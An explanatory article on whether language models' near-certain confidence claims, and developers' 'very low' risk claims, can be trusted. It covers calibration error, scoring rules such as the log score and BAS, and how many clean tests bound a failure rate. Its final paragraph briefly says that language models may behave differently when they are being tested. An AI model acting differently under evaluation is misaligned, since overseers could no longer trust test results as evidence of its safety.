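# Whether Language Models and the People Who Oversee Them Can Be Trusted When They Claim Near Certainty

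## What calibration means and why the extremes are a separate problem

A claim of near certainty puts the probability of something very close to 0 or 1. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such claims about their own answers. A model asked which element has atomic number 74 may answer "tungsten" and give its confidence as 99.9%. The companies that build the models make similar claims about danger. Anthropic (2025) concluded in a pilot risk report that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

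Tungsten is the right answer, but a model that was only 70% sure would have been just as right. A probability of this kind is a measure of how sure the speaker is, since the element itself does not vary. Testing whether 99.9% is the right number therefore takes a large set of answers. If a model attaches 99.9% to each of 1,000 answers, about 999 should be right. Forty wrong answers would show that the number was badly off, even though 96% of the answers were right.

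The developer's claim is harder to test, because nobody can release Opus 4 a thousand times and count the catastrophes, and "very low" has no number attached. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the pathways to harm well enough to agree on a precise estimate. To check whether "very low" is calibrated, someone would first have to decide what rate it means and which judgements are comparable, then see whether catastrophes follow those judgements that rarely. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the people behind the report, explains why the report is not called a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). In other fields, the speaker said, that term implies rigorous methods based on decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety lacks.

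Describing risk in words also makes it hard to tell how much an estimate has changed. The summary of Anthropic's (2026) system card, or technical documentation, for its later models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 first described the alignment risk as "low". A correction in June changed this to "very low" to match the body of the document. A reader cannot tell whether the correction halved the claimed risk or cut it a hundredfold.

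### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Calibration is the agreement between the probability stated for answers and how often the answers are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a model assigns 80% to its answers, it should be right 80% of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

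A reliability diagram plots calibration. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Where confidence exceeds accuracy, points fall below it, and Michael and colleagues found that the average of the eleven models they tested did too.

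They used ten equal bins and added an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. The extra bin matters because an ordinary top bin starts at 90%, so it combines answers with a stated error rate of one in ten and answers with a stated error rate of one in 10,000. A point on the diagonal in that bin shows only that confidence matches accuracy on average across all its answers.

A good calibration diagram also depends on which questions were asked. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so a suitable mix of the two could look calibrated even if the models were miscalibrated on each. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use the term "strong calibration" only for estimates that are right for every combination of patient characteristics, which they call a utopian goal.

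Researchers usually boil the diagram down to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b) \rvert$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes ECE as the average vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal. An ECE of zero is perfect, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) treats anything above 0.2 as high.

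### Two places to find a model's confidence

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its output, as a number or in words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Token probability is the probability a model's output layer gives to each possible next token before the model writes one. On a multiple-choice question, a tester with access to these probabilities can take those for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to sum to 1.

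These two numbers can differ. The model generates "99%" as tokens, like the rest of its text, and may write it after an answer to which the output layer gave a probability of only 0.7. Token probability is also harder to use for free-form answers, because "tungsten", "wolfram" and "it is tungsten" are the same answer but split the probability between them.

Verbalized confidence is practical because anyone can get it from a single reply, without access to the model's workings. But when Wang and colleagues sampled three models on a set of mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of the responses came with a confidence below 50%. Most responses gave one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

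Even the way a test processes a model's answers can change a claim of near certainty. Michael and colleagues asked models for a probability on every option and rescaled the figures when they did not sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to one option and 0.05 to another. Rescaling lowers its confidence in the first option to about 95%, which raises the implied error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 21.

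### Discrimination

Confidence figures can be useful without being calibrated if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that ECE measures whether answers given 0.7 confidence are right about 70% of the time, while AUROC measures whether errors tend to come first when answers are sorted from low confidence to high.

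Calibration and discrimination can each be present without the other. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, as Wang and colleagues point out, but no discrimination. A model that gives 99.99% confidence to every right answer and 99.9% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but anyone who takes those numbers at face value will be badly misled. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a milder version of this second problem in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, which combine strong discrimination with high ECE.

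Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, when tested on 2 million British patients. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other overestimated risk and selected 206. Rules such as "accept the answer if confidence is above 99%" or "release the model if the risk is below one in 10,000" also use thresholds, so they are unreliable if the numbers near the threshold are wrong, even when the ranking is good.

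### Why 99% and 99.99% are far apart

Confidence levels of 99% and 99.99% are about one percentage point apart, as are 50% and 51%. But 99% confidence means expecting to be wrong once in 100 times, and 99.99% means once in 10,000, a hundredfold difference in the error rate.

Odds show how much more a percentage point matters near certainty than near 50%. The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1, 51% is about 1.04 to 1, 99% is 99 to 1 and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1. To go from 50% to 99%, a reasoner needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Going from 99% to 99.99% takes further evidence that is slightly stronger (a factor of 101), even though the probability rises by less than one percentage point.

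The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale, where "very low" could reasonably describe a risk of 1% or of 0.01%. If developers released 100 models, each with an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. With a 0.01% risk each, it would be about 1%.

### Overextremity, general overconfidence and narrow intervals

Overextremity means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the frequencies justify. *Perioperative risk scores*, a paper on predicting surgical risk, describes a model that is accurate for patients at medium risk but predicts a risk near 100% for groups in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and near 0% for groups in which 25% do.

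Michael and colleagues measure general overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. An average like this would not reveal the surgical model's errors if its two extreme groups were the same size, because the errors would cancel and the average prediction would be about right.

Medical statisticians therefore keep separate numbers for the two faults. In the scheme that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the calibration intercept captures general over- or underestimation and should be 0. The calibration slope captures the spread of the estimates and should be 1, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The slope applies to the logarithm of the odds, so with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5 the true odds are the square root of the stated odds. A claim at 50% is then still correct, and the damage grows towards the end of the scale:

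| Stated probability | Stated odds | Errors claimed per 10,000 | Actual errors per 10,000 (slope 0.5) | Actual errors as a multiple of those claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 100 | 913 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10 | 307 | 31 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

A slope of 0.5 is poor but realistic. A coronary artery disease model built on patients from 18 European and American centres had a slope of 0.63 when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. A common cause of low slopes is overfitting, in which a model learns the random noise in its training data and makes overconfident predictions from patterns that do not carry over to new cases.

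Tests of language models often blur the distinction because they record only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. With two options, that confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so there is no lower half of the scale where errors could offset those at the top. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) makes a related criticism of experiments that ask people to choose between two options. Being too sure of one option is the same as being too sure that the other is false, so these experiments cannot separate different kinds of overconfidence.

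A model can be underconfident on average and overconfident when it is nearly certain. For example, a model might give 900 answers at 70% confidence and get 85% of them right, and give 100 answers at 99.9% confidence and get 98% right. On average it is underconfident by about 13 points, but its 99.9% answers are wrong 20 times as often as that confidence implies.

Models vary in how well calibrated they are at the extremes. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that confidence falls towards 0 when accuracy is low and jumps to nearly 1 once accuracy passes some threshold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* measured calibration at each confidence level on a task of filling gaps in proofs, and found that the two highest levels were the worst calibrated for almost all the models. The exception was GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, whose calibration error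 was only 0.008 at the top level but as high as 0.5 elsewhere. So a model's overall calibration score doesn't show whether it is well calibrated at the top of the scale.

People also give ranges that are too narrow, which Moore and Healy call overprecision. Experimenters ask for ranges that have a 90% chance of containing a quantity such as the length of the Nile, and people's ranges contain the true value less than half the time. The error is large, but people claimed only 90% confidence. Overprecision differs from overextremity because it concerns the width of a range given at a fixed probability, not the probability someone attaches to a claim.

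### How an average hides the extremes

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated on 9,000 of them. It gives the other 1,000 a confidence of 99.9%, and 98% of those are right. The gap in that group is 0.999 − 0.980 = 0.019. Since the group is a tenth of the total and the rest add nothing, the ECE is 0.0019, or about 0.002.

That would be an excellent result, since the systems in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* had ECEs from about 0.03 to 0.10, fifteen to fifty times as large. But someone who relies on the 1,000 near-certain answers without checking them would get 20 errors when they expected one.

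Wide bins can hide even the small gap that remains. If the top bin also holds 3,000 answers at 95%, and 95.6% of those turn out right, the model's slight underconfidence on them offsets nearly all of its overconfidence on the other 1,000, and the bin's point sits almost on the diagonal. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time and always claims 99.99% has an ECE of just under 0.01, even though its errors are 100 times as frequent as claimed.

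Reporting the largest gap in any bin instead of the average, a measure known as maximum calibration error, does not help much here. In the example of 10,000 answers it comes to 0.019 at best, which still looks small because it, like the average, is a difference between percentages. *Socrates Loss* leaves the measure out because bins with few answers make it unstable. A more direct check is to divide the number of errors at a given confidence level by the number implied by the model's stated confidence. Scoring rules such as the Brier score and the log score instead grade each answer individually, though they differ greatly in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake.

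### Tail calibration in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters use a similar name, tail calibration, for a different idea. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, consider forecasts that give a whole distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and assess only the part above a high threshold t. Rainfall should exceed t as often as the forecasts predicted on average, P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)], where Y is the actual rainfall and F(t) is the forecast probability that it stays at or below t. When rainfall does exceed t, the amounts should also be spread as the forecasts predicted. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as t approaches the highest possible value. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define it at a chosen threshold and note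 that neither ordinary calibration nor tail calibration implies the other. When they trained models of British wind speeds to be better calibrated for extreme winds, calibration for ordinary winds got worse.

Forecasts of record heat illustrate this measure. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared three-day-ahead forecasts for land areas worldwide in 2022. Temperatures in the top tenth of the historical range occurred 1.14 times as often as the European weather centre's physics-based system had forecast, and record-breaking temperatures occurred 1.48 times as often. Record-breaking temperatures occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext2, an AI system, had forecast.

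In this literature, "extreme" describes the event, whereas in "extreme confidence" it describes the probability. A 30% forecast of record heat is a moderate probability of an extreme event. The 99.9% on tungsten is an extreme probability about something ordinary, and because an answer is either right or wrong, there is no tail of outcomes to examine. Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 is extreme in both senses, since it gives a tiny probability of an enormous harm. The heat study is possible because a single year of weather supplies a great many records to count, and the Opus 4 claim has no similar supply of cases.

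## How scoring rules punish extreme confidence

Unlike ECE, a scoring rule grades each answer separately, using the stated confidence q and the outcome a (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). The score is usually a loss, so lower is better.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if the best expected score comes from stating what one believes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write the condition for a rule S, with p as the true probability that the answer is right:

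$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(p,a) \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(q,a)\quad\text{for every } q$$

If every q other than p does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier, log and spherical scores all pass that test:

$$\text{Brier: } (q-a)^2$$

$$\text{Log: } -a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

$$\text{Spherical: } -\frac{qa+(1-q)(1-a)}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$$

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The spherical score is minus that probability divided by the length of the vector (q, 1 − q), so it lies between −1 and 0.

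The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. A model that is right with probability p and states q has an expected loss of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The model incurs the first term whatever it states. The second term is the extra loss from misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q = p. The same subtraction for the log score gives an extra loss of

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

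which is also zero at q = p and positive everywhere else. Its unit is the nat, because it uses natural logarithms.

### The cost of a false 99.99%

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but claims more:

| Stated confidence | Extra Brier loss | Extra spherical loss | Extra log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.0046 | 0.144 |
| 99.99% | 0.0100 | 0.0055 | 0.596 |
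| 99.9999% | 0.0100 | 0.0055 | 1.056 |

When claims are right 90% of the time, stating 99% confidence incurs extra loss compared with stating 90%. Raising the stated confidence from 99% to 99.99% increases that extra loss by less than a quarter under the Brier score but roughly quadruples it under the log score. Each further nine adds about 0.23 nats of log loss, without limit, while the extra Brier loss can never exceed 0.01, the square of the gap between 90% and 100%.

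The contrast between Brier loss and log loss is sharper for models that are usually right. In the earlier example, 98% of 1,000 answers given at 99.9% confidence were right. If the stated confidence had been 98%, the average Brier loss would have been 0.0196. Stating 99.9% raises it to 0.0200, an increase of about 2% that most readers of a results table would ignore. The same overstatement raises the average log loss from 0.098 to 0.139, an increase of 42%.

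### A score that rewards false certainty

A natural way to score confidence is to add c points for a right answer given at confidence c and subtract c points for a wrong one. This symmetric linear score is not proper. Its expected value is

$$pc-(1-p)c=(2p-1)c$$

which rises with c whenever p is above one half. A model that is 51% sure does best by claiming 100%.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had language models play 50 rounds of a multiple-choice game that scored their confidence, then put the record of the game before each new question. Their main rule was a log score with confidence capped at 99%. At 90% confidence, a model won 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong; at 99%, it won 60 or lost 187. Before rounding, moving from 90% to 99% adds about 4 points to the gain and about 100 to the loss, so it raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 96%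 chance of being right.

They also tried a linear rule for questions with four options, which adds c − 1/4 points for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They described it as strictly proper, but it rewards overstating confidence: a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.07 points for stating 60% and 0.148 for stating 99%. Switching rules changed average ECE by only 0.011, probably because the models only saw their scores in a prompt and weren't trained to maximize them. If the linear rule were used as a training reward, it would teach a model to claim certainty.

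### The break-even threshold

Scoring rules look like arbitrary formulas until one asks what somebody would do with the confidence figure. Suppose a user gains G by acting on a right answer, loses L by acting on a wrong one, and gets nothing by leaving it alone. Acting is worthwhile if pG is at least (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

$$p \ge t = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If the loss from a wrong answer is nine times the gain from a right one, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. A threshold of 99.99% requires a loss 9,999 times the gain. That ratio is unusual for trivia but ordinary for a decision that could kill someone. The same formula applies to releasing a model, although the loss is much harder to estimate.

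Now suppose the model claims 99% when the true probability is 90%. A user with a threshold of 80% would have acted anyway, and one with a threshold of 99.5% still holds back. Overstated confidence harms users whose thresholds lie between the true probability and the stated one. At a threshold of 95%, for example, where L is 19 times G, the user acts and loses G on average.

### Every proper score is an average over thresholds

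To add up the damage across users, scale each user's stakes so that L + G = 1. The loss from a bad action is then t, and the gain forgone by ignoring a right answer is 1 − t. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the resulting loss for a user with threshold t as

$$L_t(q,a)=a(1-t)\,\mathbf{1}\{q<t\}+(1-a)\,t\,\mathbf{1}\{q\ge t\}$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero if it does not. Mark Schervish, a statistician, proved in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these losses:

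$$S(q,a)=\int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(q,a)\,dt$$

with weights w(t) that are never negative. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

For smooth scores the argument is short. Write ℓ₁(q) for the loss when the answer is right and ℓ₀(q) for the loss when it is wrong. If the score is proper, the expected loss pℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)ℓ₀(q) has its minimum at q = p, so its slope there is zero:

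$$p\,\ell_1'(p)+(1-p)\,\ell_0'(p)=0$$

So ℓ₀′(p)/p and −ℓ₁′(p)/(1 − p) are equal, and we can call their shared value w(p). It cannot be negative, or honesty would maximize expected loss instead of minimizing it. Integrating ℓ₀′(t) = t w(t) from 0 to q, and ℓ₁′(t) = −(1 − t) w(t) from q to 1, gives Schervish's formula if a right answer at 100% and a wrong one at 0% both have zero loss. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a fuller proof for readers in philosophy.

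Equal weights produce the Brier score. With w(t) = 2, a wrong answer has a loss of

$$\int_0^q 2t\,dt=q^2$$

and a right one has a loss of (1 − q)², as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) also works out. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), a wrong answer has a loss of

$$\int_0^q \frac{dt}{1-t}=-\ln(1-q)$$

and a right one has a loss of −ln q, which together make the log score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, build training rewards from both weightings.

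The log score's weight grows without bound near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes when comparing ways to combine forecasts. Its total weight between two thresholds is the difference in their log odds. That difference is 4.60 between 50% and 99% and 4.62 between 99% and 99.99%, so the log score gives slightly more weight to users with thresholds in the higher range. The Brier score gives users with thresholds between 50% and 99% about 50 times as much weight as those between 99% and 99.99%. The spherical score concentrates its weight further towards the middle, with 2.8 times as much at 50% as at either end.

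Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how much the extremes matter, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time, but one always states 90% confidence and the other always states 99.99%. The second is wrong 300 times as often as it claims, yet it has the better Brier score (0.030 against 0.034) and the better ECE. Its log score is worse, at 0.276 against 0.171. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that proper scores often disagree about rankings in practice. Neither score is wrong here, because the better model depends on how confident a user must be before acting. The second model is better for most users with thresholds between 90% and 97%, since it leads them to act on answers that are reliable enough for them, but it misleads users with thresholds between 97% and 99.99%.

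Other weightings are possible. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which deals with AI agents' forecasts of their own success, uses a family of weights proportional to

$$t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$$

Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, and letting both go to 0 gives the weights of the log score.

### The dispute over the infinite penalty

Under the log score, a model that states 100% and is wrong has an infinite loss, and no number of later right answers can make its average finite. To compare theories by how well they predict experiments, Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, argued for the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version, because it is the only rule with four desirable properties. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, describes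 one of them, neutrality, which requires the same expected penalty for stating q when the truth is p as for stating p when the truth is q. The quadratic rule is neutral because its penalty depends on the squared gap between p and q, but the log score is not. Under the log score, claiming 99.99% when the truth is 90% adds 0.596 nats of expected loss, while claiming 90% when the truth is 99.99% adds 0.105.

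Selten's main complaint was that the log score is "hypersensitive". Two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in ordinary distance and still have expected log losses that differ by an arbitrarily large amount. Theories rarely give a good reason to put the probability of some outcome at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. But if the outcome occurs, the log loss is 11.5 nats for the first figure and 23 for the second. Over 1,000 trials, that single difference would outweigh a steady advantage of 0.01 nats per trial. Similarly, a developer estimating the risk from a model has little evidence for choosing between "one in 100,000" and "one in 10 billion".

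McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, replies that an infinite penalty is fair when an event given zero probability happens. Someone who gives an event zero probability should be willing to bet against it on any terms, any number of times, so that belief deserves unlimited losses. For any probability above zero, the loss is finite and modest. If an event given a probability of one in a trillion happens, the loss is about 40 bits, or 28 nats. Small errors about rare events also add little to the average loss. If a coin lands on its edge once in 10,000 tosses and a forecaster gave that a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the extra loss is about 0.0013 nats per toss.

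McCutcheon argues for the log score on different grounds. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. For example, a coin is tossed, and a die is rolled only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70% but disagree about the die. If the coin lands heads, the quadratic rule gives them different scores even though the die is never rolled. Bickel found the same oddity in exams at Stanford, where students put probabilities on four possible answers. On one question, 28% of the class would have been part of a pair in which, under quadratic scoring, one student put more probability on the right answer than the other but scored no better.

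That argument does not apply to a single answer that is either right or wrong, because all three rules then depend only on q. The disagreement about extremes remains, and there Selten's premise seems to support the log score. If nobody can tell 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻¹⁰, a forecaster can state 10⁻⁵. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰, the expected penalty is about 0.00001 nats per trial. Stating 10⁻¹⁰ when the truth is 10⁻⁵ carries a penalty about ten times as large. The log score thus gives forecasters a reason to claim near certainty only when they have evidence for it, although the result of a small test can still depend on a single surprise.

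Human forecasters may also hedge if they are risk-averse, stating less confidence than they have. Bickel calculated that over most of the probability range they would do this less under the log score than under the other two rules, despite the log score's infinite penalty. This advantage disappears near certainty. With two options and Bickel's scaling of the rules, the gap between the scores for being right and being wrong is widest under the log score once the stated probability passes about 90%.

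### Clipping

Even Shuford and colleagues, whose result McCutcheon builds on, asked "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" Language models raise the same practical problem because they sometimes state 100% and are wrong.

The usual compromise is to clip confidences before scoring, replacing any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any below ε with ε. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the largest possible log loss is 9.21 nats. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that a clipped score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, but other reports can tie with it because all confidences past the same limit are scored alike. For example, a model that believes 99.995% can state 100% without worsening its expected score.

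In Schervish's terms, clipping sets the weight to zero for every threshold outside the range. Clipping at 99.99% assumes that no user needs more confidence than that, so the limit should suit the intended use. The 99% cap in Fang and colleagues' game is harmless for teaching a model to be less sure of trivia, but it would make a test useless for checking claims of one error in 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in ε also adds 2.3 nats to the penalty for every wrong answer given at 100%.

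### BAS: scoring the decision to answer or abstain

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, start from the decision and derive a score for language models, the Behavioral Alignment Score. A user with threshold t gets 1 for a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, and gets 0 if the model abstains. The model counts as answering when its verbalized confidence q is at least t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight gives

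$$U(q,a)=\begin{cases} q & \text{if right}\\ q+\ln(1-q) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

Higher scores are better, and a model that never answers scores 0. A wrong answer scores −1.40 at 90% confidence, −3.62 at 99% and −8.21 at 99.99%. A right answer at 99.99% scores about 1, so one error at that confidence cancels about eight right answers. If a model states confidence q and has probability p of being right, its expected score is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is highest when q = p, so the measure is proper.

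The gain in BAS is 1 at every threshold t, and the total stakes grow as 1/(1 − t), so equal weights do not produce the Brier score. They make BAS the member of the adjustable family with α = 1 and β = 0, which behaves like the log score near 100% and like the Brier score near 0%.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. One model answers two questions, one rightly and one wrongly, and states 99.9% confidence in both answers. A second model has the same results but states 0.1% for both. Their log losses are identical, 3.45, because log loss penalizes doubting a right answer as much as trusting a wrong one. The first model's BAS is −2.45, while the second's is 0.0005. The second model is useless but does no harm, since almost every user would ignore its answers.

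Wu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Every model scored above zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with scores from 0.39 to 0.76, but below zero on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, with scores from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. A negative score means that, on average across thresholds, a user who relied on the model's stated confidence to decide when to accept an answer would have done worse than one who ignored the model.

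Models with similar calibration errors sometimes had very different BAS values. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688 and ranked their right and wrong answers about equally well. Their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers at confidence close to 100%. More accurate models tended to have higher BAS values, with large exceptions. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, while Mistral Small got 5% right and scored −1.68. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, got 15% right and scored −6.52. A model with the same accuracy that claimed certainty on every problem would score only slightly lower, at −6.83, with confidence clipped at 99.99% as Wu and colleagues did.

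A score this sensitive to rare errors is also noisy. Grok-3 Mini beat GPT-oss on AIME in both accuracy (85% against 75%) and ECE, but had a lower BAS (0.48 against 0.57). The test had only 60 problems, and the margins of error for BAS (0.44 and 0.22) are far too wide to show which model's confidence was more useful. Across models and tests, BAS closely tracked the log score because nearly all the serious errors were overconfident ones. The main advantage of BAS over the log score is that a BAS of zero has a practical meaning.

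When Wu and colleagues had models list three candidate answers with probabilities and took the most probable one, Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with little change in accuracy. Using 1,000 separate practice questions to correct GPT-4o mini's stated confidence raised its score from −3.86 to 0.001. That is barely better than not answering, but the model answered only about 9% of the questions correctly, and stating 9% confidence every time would have scored just 0.004.

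## How much testing a claim of near certainty needs

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero, and how far above depends on the number of tests. If each of n trials fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

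When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at about 3/n. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. After 30 operations without the complication, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

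Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials, since the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

The 95% describes the testing method. If a system has a failure rate of 3/n, a tester who approves systems only after n clean trials will approve it at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular approved system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

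*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule as pessimistic and warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a system can fail in ten ways, and testers run 3,000 separate trials for each without a failure. The ten bounds add up to a total failure rate of 1%. But the chance of seeing no failures in all 30,000 trials depends almost entirely on the sum of the ten rates, and the 95% bound on that sum is only 0.1%.

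### What one failure does to the bound

If a test produces failures, the exact binomial bound is the rate at which seeing that few or fewer would have a 5% chance. For one failure it solves

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}=0.05$$

which gives about 4.74/n for large n.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.0 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
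| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.6 in 1,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.1 in 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 3.5 in 1,000 | 10,500 |

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half. Another 1,700 trials without a failure nominally bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000, but a tester who runs them only after seeing a failure gives the system a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, this two-stage test approves the system 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

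### Checking a stated 99.9%

To show with 95% confidence that a model is wrong at most 0.1% of the time when it claims 99.9% certainty, a tester needs about 3,000 answers given at that certainty, all of them right. But a perfectly calibrated model would make three errors on average in 3,000 such answers, so it would fail this test about 95% of the time.

It is more useful to test whether the error rate is below twice the stated rate. With 10,000 answers given with 99.9% confidence, the tester can conclude this if at most 12 are wrong. A calibrated model would average ten errors and still fail about one time in five. If the model states 99.9% on only a tenth of questions, collecting those 10,000 answers takes 100,000 questions.

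Refuting the claim takes much less testing than supporting it. If two of the first 100 answers given with 99.9% confidence are wrong, that confidence is already hard to defend, because a calibrated model would get two or more wrong in only about 0.5% of such tests.

The top bin of a reliability diagram often has too few answers to support a claim of near certainty. Suppose it holds 50 answers given at 99.9% confidence, and all of them are right. The point sits almost on the diagonal, but the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%, which is 58 times the stated rate. If one answer is wrong, accuracy drops to 98% and the observed error rate is 20 times the stated rate, although a calibrated model would make at least one error in about 5% of such bins. Even a perfect score on a 60-problem test like the AIME set could not rule out an error rate of 4.8%.

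### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials, test cases that resemble real use, and a way to detect every failure. The system must also stay the same after the test and behave the same whether or not it is being tested. Each of these assumptions can fail for language models.

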